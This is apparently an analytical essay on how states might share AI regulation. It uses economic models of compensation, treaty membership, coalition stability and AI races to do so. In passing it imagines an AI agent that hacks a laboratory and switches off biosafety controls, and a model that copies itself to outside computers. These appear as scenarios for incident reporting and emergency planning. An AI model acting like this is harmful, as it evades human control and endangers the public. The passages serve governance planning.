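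Spolaore gives an example with three equal regions, North, Centre and South. In AI terms, suppose a separate regime costs each region $90 million a year and a shared one costs $30 million, so sharing saves each region $60 million. A majority would choose the Centre's preferred rule, which costs the North and South $75 million each because it doesn't suit them.

| | Centre | North | South | Total |
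|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving from a shared regime | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million | $180 million |
| Preference cost | 0 | −$75 million | −$75 million | −$150 million |
| Result without compensation | $60 million | −$15 million | −$15 million | $30 million |
| Compensation | −$50 million | $25 million | $25 million | 0 |
| Result with compensation | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $30 million |

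Without compensation, the North and South leave, and the three regions together lose $30 million a year. Compensation makes all three prefer to stay. Spolaore shows that if payments make every region equally well off, the regions break up only when breaking up is efficient.

Payments between regions should not always aim for equal results. Spolaore's example doesn't allow two of the regions to form a union without the third. *The Art of Making Everybody Happy* (Le Breton and Weber, 2003) proves that, under fairly general assumptions, there are payments that would stop any region from wanting to leave. These payments must narrow the gap between well-placed and badly placed regions without closing it, because the best-placed regions have a reason to leave if their burden becomes too heavy. For an evenly spread population, the right rate of compensation for disadvantaged regions is 50%.

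Compensation matters especially when opinion is divided into opposing camps. Haimanko, Le Breton and Weber show in *Transfers in a polarized country* that a highly polarised country can't remove the threat of secession without payments between regions, even when staying together is efficient. In the two-bloc example, if the larger bloc paid the smaller one between 6 and 9 per head, it could keep its ideal rule and both would gain from the merger.

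Members of a union can't be relied on to vote for such payments after they have joined. Once the borders are fixed, the half of the population further than average from the government wants as much compensation as possible, and the other half wants none. Alesina and Spolaore explain that even a tiny cost of running the scheme is then enough to make a majority vote against it. A state that expects compensation for joining an AI regime would therefore want the compensation written into the treaty.

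Spolaore gives several reasons why payments based on preferences are rare. It is hard to measure how much a region dislikes a policy, and raising the money has costs. The central government may also break its promise once a region can no longer leave easily. Italy and Austria dealt with this last problem through a 1971 treaty that gave the German-speaking province of Bolzano more autonomy and sent disputes to the International Court of Justice.

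With AI regimes, this last problem is probably milder for the state that receives the money, because leaving a treaty is much easier than seceding from a country. A state that isn't paid can withdraw, as long as it hasn't closed its own testing institute. The state that pays may face the greater risk, because it can see whether a foreign government has passed a law but can't easily see whether that government enforces it inside its developers' laboratories. It could reduce this risk by paying in yearly instalments after inspections, but the receiving state would have to admit the inspectors.

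Compensation can also conflict with fairness. Payments based on preferences ignore income, so they may go from poorer regions to richer ones. Weese, cited by Spolaore, found that Japan's national government could raise welfare by paying richer towns to merge. If the United States lost the most from a strict common rule, as North America did in the aviation model, an efficient scheme could have Brazil and Kenya paying one of the world's richest countries to make its developers safer. The Brazilian and Kenyan governments would find that hard to defend at home, even if the payment was smaller than the harm it prevented.

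## Which parts of regulation are worth sharing

States need to compensate each other less if they share only the regulatory tasks on which they roughly agree. Thirty countries could share one team that tests whether models can help with biological weapons and still keep their own laws on what a chatbot may write about politics. The efficient number of regimes can therefore differ between tasks.

The formula for people on a line can be used to estimate the cost of giving two jobs to the same regime. Suppose that a regime costs 1 for either job. States want nearly the same tests for biological weapons, so let ga be 4 for those tests and 400 for political content. The efficient number is then one regime for the tests, with a total cost of 2, and ten for political content, with a total cost of 20. If every regime had to do both jobs at a cost of 2, the best number would be seven, and the total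 would rise from 22 to about 28. A body that does both jobs may well cost less than two separate bodies, since it needs only one head office and one legal team. But combining the jobs would lower the total only if each combined body cost less than about 1.2.

### Nine policy areas

In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) sorted nine policy areas by how much states would gain from governing them internationally. They considered whether harm crosses borders, whether companies could escape strict rules by moving, whether some countries lack the capacity to regulate, and whether different countries' rules and systems need to work together.

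| Policy area | What it involves | Benefit of governing it internationally |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Supervising companies that rent out computing power | Strong |
| Content provenance | Tracing whether AI made a picture, video or text | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Testing what models can do | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Collecting reports of accidents and misuse | Strong |
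| Risk management protocols | The steps a developer takes to find and reduce risks | Strong |
| Data privacy | Protecting personal information | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Recording where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Controlling who gets advanced AI chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment of groups of people | Lower or mixed |

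The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary from one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that countries should govern the last four areas nationally or with less international involvement.

All four factors are reasons to share a job, so the ranking leaves out the drawbacks of sharing. An area could do well on every factor and still be better left to each country if governments want very different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the same four problems but sets the drawbacks of coordination against them, including lost sovereignty, fewer regulatory experiments and long negotiations. Leaving out differences in what governments want may not change many results, because bias and privacy are also areas where national values probably differ more than they do on testing.

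The Medicare breach casts some doubt on incident monitoring's high ranking. A common channel without common enforcement would have solved only the smaller part of the problem. It would have got OpenAI's warning to the right people sooner, but OpenAI had already waited four weeks before sending it, and only a deadline with a penalty would have shortened that delay.

Countries also need a common definition of a serious incident. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes an international system of risk categories modeled on the scale for nuclear accidents. But AI incidents are harder to classify than nuclear ones. If an agent breaks into a laboratory's computers and switches off the controls on a dangerous virus, the incident is both cyber and biological. Governments may also refuse to give rivals a list of unfixed flaws. The high ranking is therefore more convincing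 for common definitions and quick warnings than for a worldwide database of all incidents.

The low ranking for data privacy looks doubtful for a different reason: the estimated economic effects are large for an area where the benefits of cooperation are supposedly lower or mixed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that global GDP would fall by 4.5% and exports by 8.5% if all economies restricted their data flows. If they all combined open flows with safeguards instead, GDP would rise by 1.77% and exports by 3.6%.

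The OECD's figures, though, cover data flows across the whole economy, not just those for AI. More importantly, countries can let data cross their borders without adopting the same privacy law, as long as each accepts that the other's safeguards are good enough. Abolishing the rules would lower GDP by nearly 1% in the same model, because people would trust data services less. The low ranking is therefore reasonable for a single privacy rule, but probably too low for an agreement in which countries accept each other's safeguards.

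Ashton-Hart argues in *Avoiding an AI race that nobody wins* that reducing bias takes global cooperation, because a model needs testers from every culture and language. That is a good reason to share testers, but countries can do so without agreeing on which differences in treatment are unfair.

### Who joins, and what they let the union decide

States that share some jobs still have to decide which states take part and who may add to the list of jobs. Alesina and colleagues study both questions in their model of international unions. If N countries form a union and each spends g on a common policy, such as safety, the welfare of a member is

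U = y − g + αH(g[1 + β(N − 1)])

Here y is the country's income, α is how much it values safety, and β is the share of each member's effort that benefits every other member. H turns effort into benefit, with each extra unit of effort adding less than the last. Every country has one vote, so the union adopts the spending that its median member wants. A country outside the union chooses its own spending but is assumed to get nothing from the members' efforts. That assumption fits frontier AI badly, since outsiders are also safer when a member prevents the theft of a model.

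If H is a logarithm, a country gains from membership when

ln(1 + β(N − 1)) > r − 1 − ln r

where r is the median member's α divided by the country's own. The left side is the gain from the other members' efforts and the right side is the preference cost. In a union of five with β = 0.5, a country gains if it values safety at least 30% as much as the median member and at most seven times as much. Countries that care little about safety drop out much sooner than those that care a lot, because they place little value on what the others do for them. This is bad news for AI if the countries that care least also host the most dangerous models.

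The main results are easier to follow in dollars. Suppose that five equally large states want rules of strictness 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on the earlier scale, both for the security of model weights and for political content. As before, a state loses $10 million a year times the square of its distance from the common rule. It gains $15 million for each fellow member if they share the rule on weights, and $2 million if they share the rule on content. A tied vote leaves a rule as it is. The yearly gains, in millions of dollars, are:

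| Strictness the state wants | Five share weights only | Five share both | Three share both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | −12 | 0 (outside) |
| 4 | 50 | 48 | 14 |
| 5 | 60 | 68 | 34 |
| 6 | 50 | 48 | 14 |
| 7 | 20 | −12 | 0 (outside) |
| Total | 200 | 140 | 62 |

Alesina and colleagues prove that a union's members have adjacent preferences, and that larger spillovers never make the union smaller. In the example, all five states join to share the rule on weights. If each state gained less than $10 million from each fellow member, instead of $15 million, the states that want a 3 and a 7 would stay out.

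Their next result explains why a union may refuse an entrant even when the total gains from admitting it would exceed the losses. Suppose the state that wants a 7 is still outside and the other four share a rule on weights at strictness 4. If it joined, the median would move to 5. The state that wants a 3 would lose $15 million a year, because the benefit of one more member wouldn't make up for a rule further from what it wants. The other members and the entrant would gain $95 million between them. A simple majority would admit the entrant, but under unanimity, which the EU requires for new members, the state that wants a 3 could block it. Even a majority would refuse an entrant that moved the median too far.

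Alesina and colleagues suggest admitting such countries without giving them a vote. That wouldn't work here, because the rule would stay at 4 and the newcomer would lose $30 million a year by joining. The newcomer could instead pay the reluctant member between $15 million and $20 million. Two candidates on opposite sides of the median are easier to admit together, because they add to the spillovers without changing the policy.

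If the treaty doesn't limit the union's powers, every subject gets a common rule and members vote only on how strict it should be. The states that want a 3 and a 7 would each lose $12 million by joining, so they stay out and a union of three remains. If the states first vote on which subjects to share, four of the five prefer to leave content off the list. All five then join, and each does better than under the open-ended treaty. Alesina and colleagues prove that committing to a list in advance never makes the union smaller or its list of shared policies longer, and that a majority of members prefer the result.

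The middle state has a motive to break this commitment. Once the others have joined, it would gain another $8 million a year by adding content to the list, provided nobody left. A treaty on model security might therefore attract more members if it explicitly ruled out common content rules and made that exclusion hard to change. But AI changes quickly, and a short list that is hard to change could leave out a danger nobody foresaw.

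### Four ways to share a job

Once states have decided to share a job, they still have several ways to do it.

| Way of sharing | Savings it keeps | Preference costs it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | Nearly all, including tests, investigators and paperwork | None, unless it can treat members differently |
| A common minimum with national additions | Tests and paperwork for the minimum only | Those of states that want stricter rules |
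| Mutual recognition | Repeated tests and some of the paperwork | Most, if each state still decides what result is good enough |
| Licensed private regulators | The cost of developing tests, which a company can spread over many countries | Most, since each government sets its own targets |

A single regulator suits tests for biological weapons but not rules on political content. The other three arrangements matter most for tasks between these extremes, such as deciding how secure a developer's computers must be.

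A common minimum helps most when the result depends on the state that does the least, because it raises that state's effort. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), for example, propose certifying whole jurisdictions against minimum standards. States that want laxer rules would still have to accept stricter ones than they prefer. States that want stricter rules could add their own, but the common minimum may still leave them worse off.

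Alesina and colleagues show that members vote for a lower minimum when they expect another member to exceed it, which the paper calls "free riding by voting". Suppose three countries value safety at 5, 10 and 18, with β = 0.25. Under a uniform rule, each spends 10, the median country's choice. If the union sets only a minimum, their formulas give a minimum of 6, and the country that cares most raises its spending to 15. The other two save money and still benefit from its extra effort. The country that cares most ends up worse off than under the uniform rule, despite being free to spend more.

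The order of decisions makes a large difference. If the three countries first choose their own spending and the union then adds a common amount, that amount is 9.7. The country that cares most spends only 1.6 of its own, because it knows that if it spent more, the union would cut the common amount. All three do slightly better than under the uniform rule. States that want strict AI rules therefore have reason to be wary of agreeing on a minimum first and relying on national additions later.

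Under mutual recognition, states can accept each other's test results or each other's approvals. Suppose a British test finds that a model raises an amateur's chance of completing a dangerous experiment by 12 percentage points, and Britain approves the model. If Canada accepts only the test result, it can set its own limit, say 10 points, and bar the model. If Canada accepts British approvals, it has to admit the model, and developers have a reason to seek approval from whichever country has the loosest limit. Accepting only results avoids this as long as the countries' tests are equally good, but it saves a little less work because each country still has to make its own decision.

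Countries also need some common technical standards before they can accept each other's test results. *Advancing a Global Framework* points to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC as a model for recognising each other's ways of authenticating content. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes a UN advisory body's proposals for an AI standards exchange and a twice-yearly global policy dialogue. Such arrangements cost little, but a country that can't run tests has no results to offer in return and can't easily check the ones it accepts.

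Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose the fourth arrangement in *Regulatory Markets*. The government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators, and each developer hires one and follows its requirements. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives the example of a rule that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. The private regulator would design the tests, run them on its clients' models and tell the clients what to fix. The government would check the regulator's results and could take away its licence.

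One private regulator could hold licences in many countries and adapt its service to each government's targets. A government that wanted something unusual might have to pay more for it or do the work itself. It would then see how much extra it pays to follow its own preferences rather than share costs with other countries, which a treaty doesn't show. Hadfield also expects private companies to attract investment and staff that public agencies can't afford.

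The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a comparable private body, already regulates American stockbrokers. It writes rules for its members, subject to a government agency's approval, and can fine or expel them. But it has no competitors, whereas Hadfield's scheme depends on having several regulators. If there were only one, a government could hardly take away its licence without leaving every developer unregulated.

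Competition between private regulators is difficult at the frontier because there are so few developers. With six developers and three private regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average and could lose half its income by upsetting one of them. Hadfield replies that public regulators are open to capture too, and that a private regulator loses all its clients if it fails to meet the government's targets. That threat works only if the government can recognise a failure. If the targets concern a rare disaster, the government may see no failure for many years, so it would need its own testers to check the private ones, and part of the saving would disappear.

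*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which developers that choose oversight by an authorised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This gives developers a reason to join without a government order, but only a weak one in countries where such lawsuits are rare. The protection also removes some of the pressure that liability puts on developers, so the private body's standards would have to be good enough to replace it.

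### One central body or several

Whether to put these jobs in one international body is an older dispute. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Cihon, Maas and Kemp, defines centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade, for example, is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization, while many separate bodies and treaties deal with the environment. Cihon and his co-authors also note that a central body could be limited to a group of closely linked issues, so people can favour one without wanting a world regulator for all of AI.

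The case for a central body is strongest when regulatory tasks depend on one another. An incident in one country may show that an evaluation elsewhere missed something, and a single body would connect the two more easily. A small state can also send experts to one forum but perhaps not to ten. If several bodies cover the same problem, governments and companies can choose the one likely to give them the answer they want. Cihon and his co-authors add that how governance begins can be central to its success, which is a reason to consider the design before many separate bodies are established.

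Ball argues that a central government regulator, even within one country, would adapt too slowly to frontier AI, and that it may not be desirable for anyone to have absolute control over something so powerful. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) object that rivalry between states, badly functioning international institutions and disagreement over priorities hinder close cooperation. They would rather strengthen the existing loose collection of institutions and improve coordination between them.

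*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) goes further and argues that states and companies shouldn't wait for a global agreement. Developers' safety policies mostly try to prevent accidents, so developers, cloud companies and governments might not discuss who should do what until a crisis has begun. Mengesha proposes a registry of emergency plans. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers. Each organisation would file what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would then compare the plans and look for gaps. For example, if a developer was relying on a cloud company to shut down the copied model, but the cloud company planned to wait for a court order, the two could settle the matter beforehand.

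A country could start such a registry alone or with one ally and connect it to others later. The plans would have to be compatible, but the countries' rules could differ. Mengesha calls global coordination unrealistic at present but argues that partial coordination already has value, because participants have a better idea of how the others will respond. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players who were unsure where a catastrophic threshold lay invested far less in avoiding it, even when they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate.

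The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested such a registry for frontier AI. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations could file impressive plans they can't or don't intend to carry out, and that these plans could create false confidence. The value of partial coordination also depends on what is being coordinated. Each new participant in emergency planning improves the response a little, even if China or the United States stays out. But one outsider with an equally capable model and poor security could undo most of what participants achieve by securing their model weights.

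## Why a state may gain by staying outside

A state can gain by staying outside a common regime even if it believes the regime would be good for the world. One reason is free-riding. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as an obstacle to AI safety because each actor benefits from investment in safety but prefers that others pay for it. A state with leading developers may also hope to pull ahead while member states slow their own developers down. This second motive is to gain an advantage rather than to free-ride, and it does not apply to a country with no developers.

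Nobody can force a sovereign state to sign a treaty or stay in one, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Economists took these two conditions from a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels, where a firm outside the cartel gets the high price without limiting its own sales. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) applied the idea to pollution treaties. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work since then. Without extra incentives, typically only two or three countries join. When benefits and costs take the quadratic form that most studies use, the limit is four, however many countries there are.

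### Ten equal states

A simple version of the model shows why the number is small. Suppose n equal states each choose how much effort, q, to put into safety. Each unit of effort is worth b to every state, whichever state makes it. A state's own effort costs it cq²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

A state on its own counts only its own benefit and stops at q = b/c. A coalition of k members chooses what is best for all k together, so each member counts the benefit to the other members too and goes up to q = kb/c. Outsiders stay at b/c. Measured in units of b²/c, the payoffs are:

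- each member: k²/2 + n − k
- each outsider: k² + n − k − ½

A member that leaves a coalition of k becomes an outsider to a coalition of k − 1. Comparing the two payoffs gives its gain from leaving:

(k − 1)(k − 3)/2

This is negative for two members, zero for three and positive for any larger number. No coalition above three is stable, whatever n, b and c are. (At exactly three, a member is indifferent, and the usual assumption is that it stays.) With ten states, the payoffs are:

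| Members | Each member gets | A member that left would get | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9.5 | 95 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 112 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 21.5 | 185 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 29.5 | 235 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | – | 500 |

Every state would much prefer a treaty of all ten to no treaty. But a state that left would cut its own costs from 50 to 0.5, while its benefit from everybody's effort would fall only from 100 to 82. The treaty that survives has three members and achieves 12% of the possible gain. With a hundred states, it would still have three members and achieve about 0.1% of the possible gain.

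The example makes the generous assumption that outsiders keep up their own effort when the members do more. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) gives a three-player example in which the third player cuts its contribution from 1/4 to 1/6 when the other two cooperate. The three are still better off in total, but the two that cooperate are worse off than before. The same could happen if the United States cut its own testing budget because Britain and the EU were testing more.

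### Thresholds and weakest links

In the ten-state example, every unit of effort is equally useful, but some joint efforts achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. For instance, a developer may refuse to give a group of countries access to an unreleased model unless their combined market is too valuable to lose.

Suppose success takes 20 units of effort in total and is worth 5 to each of the ten states, and an effort of q still reduces a state's payoff by q²/2. If k members share the work equally, each loses 200/k². With seven members, each loses about 4.1, which is less than the benefit of 5. With six, each would lose about 5.6, so they would give up. The treaty would therefore end if any of the seven left, so they all stay. The other three states benefit without contributing, but the treaty achieves 71% of the possible gain instead of 12%.

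A threshold makes full membership stable only if the effort is just worthwhile for ten states together but not for nine. Here, success must be worth between 2 and about 2.5 to each state. If it is worth more, some states can leave safely. A threshold also makes it hard to begin, because no state gains by being the first to contribute. A treaty can avoid this problem by taking effect only once enough states have ratified it. But the states need to know roughly where the threshold is, and in the climate experiments that Mengesha cites, players who didn't know invested far less.

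Free-riding almost disappears when every state is only as safe as the least careful one, as with the dykes on Hirshleifer's island. If ten equal states each get b times the lowest effort among them, they all want the same level, b/c, and none gains by doing less. They still have to trust one another, because if nine states expect the tenth to be careless, their own care is wasted. An outcome in which no state makes an effort is therefore also stable.

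Agreement is harder when states benefit unequally. Suppose nine states each gain 1 from each unit of the lowest effort, the tenth gains only 0.2, and effort costs each state q²/2. The tenth stops at 0.2, and the others have no reason to go further. The best common level is 0.92. At that level, the tenth state would lose about 0.26 and the other nine would gain about 2.85 in total, so a payment of 0.03 from each of the nine would be enough to persuade it. But each of the nine would prefer that the other eight pay, so there is again an incentive to free-ride, though a weaker one.

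A treaty on securing the weights of equally capable models should suffer little from free-riding among the states that host the models, because it is close to the weakest-link case. A treaty to reduce the ordinary damage from escaped agents would face much the same difficulty as the ten-state example.

### Unequal states and the few that host developers

Countries also differ in how much harm they suffer and how much they would have to give up. Grabisch and colleagues report that Pavlova and de Zeeuw found large pollution treaties can be stable among unequal countries, but only if they include countries that gain a lot from emitting and suffer little from pollution. Such countries contribute little, so membership grows while emissions hardly fall. An AI treaty could similarly gain dozens of members that have no AI developers and barely change how developers behave.

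Grabisch and colleagues give an example of four countries, three of them vulnerable to pollution and one not. Their combined payoff is 23.7 without a treaty and 27.8 if all four join, but only treaties between two vulnerable countries last. The country that is not vulnerable gets 4.5 outside the full treaty and 3.1 inside it, so it leaves unless it faces a penalty of at least 1.424 for doing so, perhaps damage to its reputation.

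Even that cost of leaving doesn't guarantee full membership, because it keeps members in but gives outsiders no reason to join. Once two vulnerable countries have a treaty, the third still does better outside. If countries look only one step ahead, the model's random process ends with all four inside about 19% of the time, and only when the invulnerable country moves first. Grabisch and his co-authors argue that farsighted countries would choose the paths that lead to full membership, since all four then do at least as well as they would otherwise.

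For frontier AI, the most important inequality among states is that few have developers to regulate. Suppose ten states benefit from safety as before, but only three host developers and only their effort counts. A treaty among all three hosts is then just stable. It raises the total for the ten states from 28.5 to 76.5, about 40% of the way to the maximum of 150. With only two hosts, each would strictly lose by leaving. The limit of three members therefore matters much less for rules on developers than for climate change, where almost every country has emissions to cut.

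This result is fairly hopeful, since most of the leading developers are in only two countries. But if there were half a dozen equally important hosts, the limit would again leave several of them outside. The three hosts also ignore what their effort is worth to the other seven states. To get from 76.5 to 150, those seven would have to pay the hosts to do more, and each would prefer the others to pay.

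### What happens after a state leaves

The three-member result assumes that when one state leaves, the rest carry on without it. If they abandoned the treaty instead, a state would get 9.5 rather than 81.5 by leaving the treaty of ten, so it would stay. On this basis, some economists have proposed treaties that include every country.

A similar threat works when states meet year after year. Suppose a member of the treaty of ten secretly cuts its effort to what it would do alone. It gets 90.5 a year instead of 50 until the others notice, and 9.5 a year after they stop cooperating. If they notice within a year, the state gains nothing by cheating as long as it values next year at least half as much as this one. In this model, that one-half threshold is the same for any number of states. A government that values each year 10% less than the previous one would be deterred even if its cheating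 stayed hidden for six years.

States may be less patient about AI. Suppose the same government also thinks there is a 40% chance each year that someone wins the AI race for good, after which no punishment matters. It then values a benefit next year at 54% of the same benefit this year, and to deter it from cheating, the other states would have to catch it within about a year.

The threat is also hard to believe. If one state left the treaty of ten, the other nine would get 41.5 each by carrying on and only 9.5 by giving up, so they would be tempted to forgive. Barrett's second model covers repeated play and allows only punishments that the members wouldn't later want to renegotiate, and he found that such treaties could still do little. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett adds that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, and that strong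 trade restrictions may lack credibility too.

Later work is somewhat more optimistic. Grabisch and colleagues mention a model by Karp and Sakamoto in which an effective agreement can emerge among countries that can't commit themselves for long but can discuss what would follow if they reopened negotiations. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis assume that a state thinking of leaving works out which others would follow it, rather than expecting them all to stay or all to leave.

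In the ten-state example, this would make a treaty of eight stable. Each member gets 34. If one left, the remaining seven would get 27.5 each, and two more would leave because they would get 29.5 outside a treaty of five. The treaty of five would last by the same reasoning, so the first state to leave would also end up with 29.5, less than the 34 it got as a member. The total for all ten would be 403 instead of 143. But this takes a lot of confidence in other governments' calculations. If the first state expected the other seven to stay, it would expect to get 51.5 by leaving, and would leave.

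### Building an agreement in steps

Heitzig studies binding agreements that states build up in stages. A few states form a bloc, others form a second bloc, and the blocs can then sign a wider agreement as units. Every state covered by an agreement has to approve it, but in the version closest to real treaties, any one member can cancel it. Cancelling a bloc also cancels every wider agreement the bloc has signed. States that sign a new agreement share the gain from it, so each does better than it would without that agreement.

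With ten equal states, two blocs of five would give each state a payoff of 37.5, and an agreement between the blocs would raise it to 50. A state that cancelled the wider agreement would fall back to 37.5. If it also cancelled its own bloc's agreement, it would get 29.5. Either way it would be worse off, at least until the others signed a new agreement.

Heitzig proves that a full agreement lasts once the players reach it, however patient they are. Intuitively, any player that wanted to break it up could have broken up its own bloc before the final step, and so wouldn't have signed. He also proves that the players reach a full agreement in three cases: when they care little enough about the future, when there are only three of them, and when the dispute over how to divide the gains is small compared with each player's share of them. In other cases, nobody has proved whether they could go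 on forming and dissolving smaller agreements forever.

Impatience makes states more likely to join a common regime, because a patient state loses little by holding out for a better share. In the ten-state example, members of the first bloc get 17.5 each while the other five states get 29.5 each, so every state would rather let others form the first bloc. Fast negotiations strengthen this incentive, because a state loses less by turning down an offer.

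The model also does not allow one member to quit while the others stay together, which is the move that limits treaties to three members. Real treaties usually do allow this. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement, and both treaties continued. Heitzig also assumes that states can pay each other any amount. His results are therefore better evidence that blocs can merge than that a worldwide AI treaty would hold together. They fit a deal between the EU and one or two other hosts reasonably well, because that deal would probably collapse if one of them left.

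### The race for advantage

A free-rider wants other states, including its rivals, to be as careful as possible and make their models safer. A state in a race gains from its rivals' caution because they fall behind. If the benefits of winning are large enough, a racing state may stay outside even if membership requires no money or staff.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analyse this choice for two powers considering a treaty on frontier AI. Hardware in AI chips would let each check how the other used them. They give the treaty a value of 1 to each side and call the value of winning the race U(W). Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and P(win) is a state's chance of winning if it doesn't. A state does better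 by joining if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(win) < 1

For example, Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10%. The 10% is partly based on a survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With these values, a state joins if its chance of winning is below 74%.

They conclude that a leader with an 80% chance of winning may still join, given plausible values. It wouldn't with the values in their own example, because staying out would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 for joining. That example assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe. The leader would join if it put the chance above about 17%. At 20%, for example, staying out is worth only 0.96. The decision depends on the leader's own estimate of the risk, so two governments with the same lead and ambitions could decide differently if only one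 believes its safety researchers.

The conclusion also depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. Keeping the leader's chance at 80% and changing only U(W) gives:

| Value of winning, if the treaty is worth 1 | Chance of catastrophe above which the leader joins |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 17% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 5 | 75% |

A laggard with a 20% chance of winning would join in every row if it saw any risk. Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that mostly wants to keep what it has would set it near 1, while one that valued every extra bit of territory and resources equally would set it between 2 and 10. Nobody outside the state can measure this value, and an election may change it. If the leader sees a 20% chance of catastrophe, raising the value of winning from 1.5 to 1.6 is enough to keep the leader out.

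Assuming that losing is as bad as a catastrophe also makes the treaty look more attractive. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the leader in their example would join the treaty only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 23%.

The laggard could persuade the leader to join by offering concessions. At the original values, the leader gets 1.08 outside the treaty and the laggard gets 0.27. If the laggard gave the leader 0.1 of its benefit from the treaty, the leader would get 1.1 inside and the laggard 0.9, so both would prefer to join. Keeping the treaty is easier than getting both sides to enter it. If each side can detect violations quickly, a side that cheats has little more than a 50% chance of winning, and cheating is worth about 0.68, less than either side gets by complying. A treaty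 could therefore be stable once both sides joined, yet never begin because the leader won't enter without concessions.

### Whether the leader or the laggard holds out

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that the state that is behind can be harder to persuade to pause than the leader. They model two states that each choose whether to observe a moratorium or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused, but pausing lowers a state's chance of winning against a rival that races. The harm from a catastrophe, C, can be larger than the value of winning, which is set at 1.

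Suppose the winner takes everything, there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning if both states race or both pause. According to the paper's formulas, the leader will pause alongside the laggard if C is at least 0.04, but the laggard will pause alongside the leader only if C is at least 3.1. When C is between about 2.9 and 3.1, the leader pauses even though the laggard races. If the two states are level, each will pause alongside the other once C reaches 1.6, but below 8.9 it will do so only if it trusts the other to pause too.

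The two models differ on which state would hold out because their agreements preserve different amounts of the leader's advantage. Aarne and Petrie's treaty keeps a rough balance of power, so a leader that joins gives up its likely victory. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader will probably still win, and win safely, after both states pause, while the laggard gives up its best chance of overtaking. A treaty that freezes the current order would therefore suit the United States better if it is ahead, while one that shares the benefits of AI equally would suit China better. Negotiators would have to decide how much of the lead a treaty preserves before they could know which state needs persuading.

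Both models have only two states, and in the moratorium model each state chooses only once. Roussel and his co-authors expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

### Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

In both models, the risk of a large enough catastrophe makes states hold back. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion for a race that has already begun. If a state expects its rival to release a dangerous system anyway, it faces the same catastrophe whether it waits or not. The size of the risk therefore doesn't affect its decision, which depends only on the advantage of being first. Tan also concludes that smaller disasters won't stop such a race, because they don't change the prize for winning.

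The argument holds only if the state's own restraint does not change the risk. Suppose whoever releases a system first creates a 15% chance of catastrophe. If the rival is certain to go ahead, waiting leaves the chance at 15%. If there is a 50% chance that the rival would also wait, waiting cuts it to 7.5%, and the size of the catastrophe again affects the state's decision. Tan contrasts his result with a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the period before a race begins, when states can still choose whether to cooperate. They find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first. A treaty is therefore probably easier to agree on before either side believes the other is about to finish.

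*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic and treats the race as a trust dilemma. It argues that no state would gain by building superintelligence if it could trust, even to a limited extent, that the others weren't building it, so a treaty would need little enforcement. In a prisoners' dilemma, to which Barrett (1999) compares many shared-resource problems, each player does better by not cooperating even if the others cooperate. Inspections may be enough to secure cooperation in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoners' dilemma somebody also has to change the payoffs.

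Which description fits may depend on how dangerous the race is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two competing firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is a race. When it is high, the firms slow to the pace of safety research without government intervention. In between, either can happen, and the threat of a future race can lead both firms to hold back now.

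When the risk of disaster is the same however far ahead of safety the leader gets, the firms earn more by going slowly together than by racing together if the yearly risk is at least

(1 − g)(α − β)

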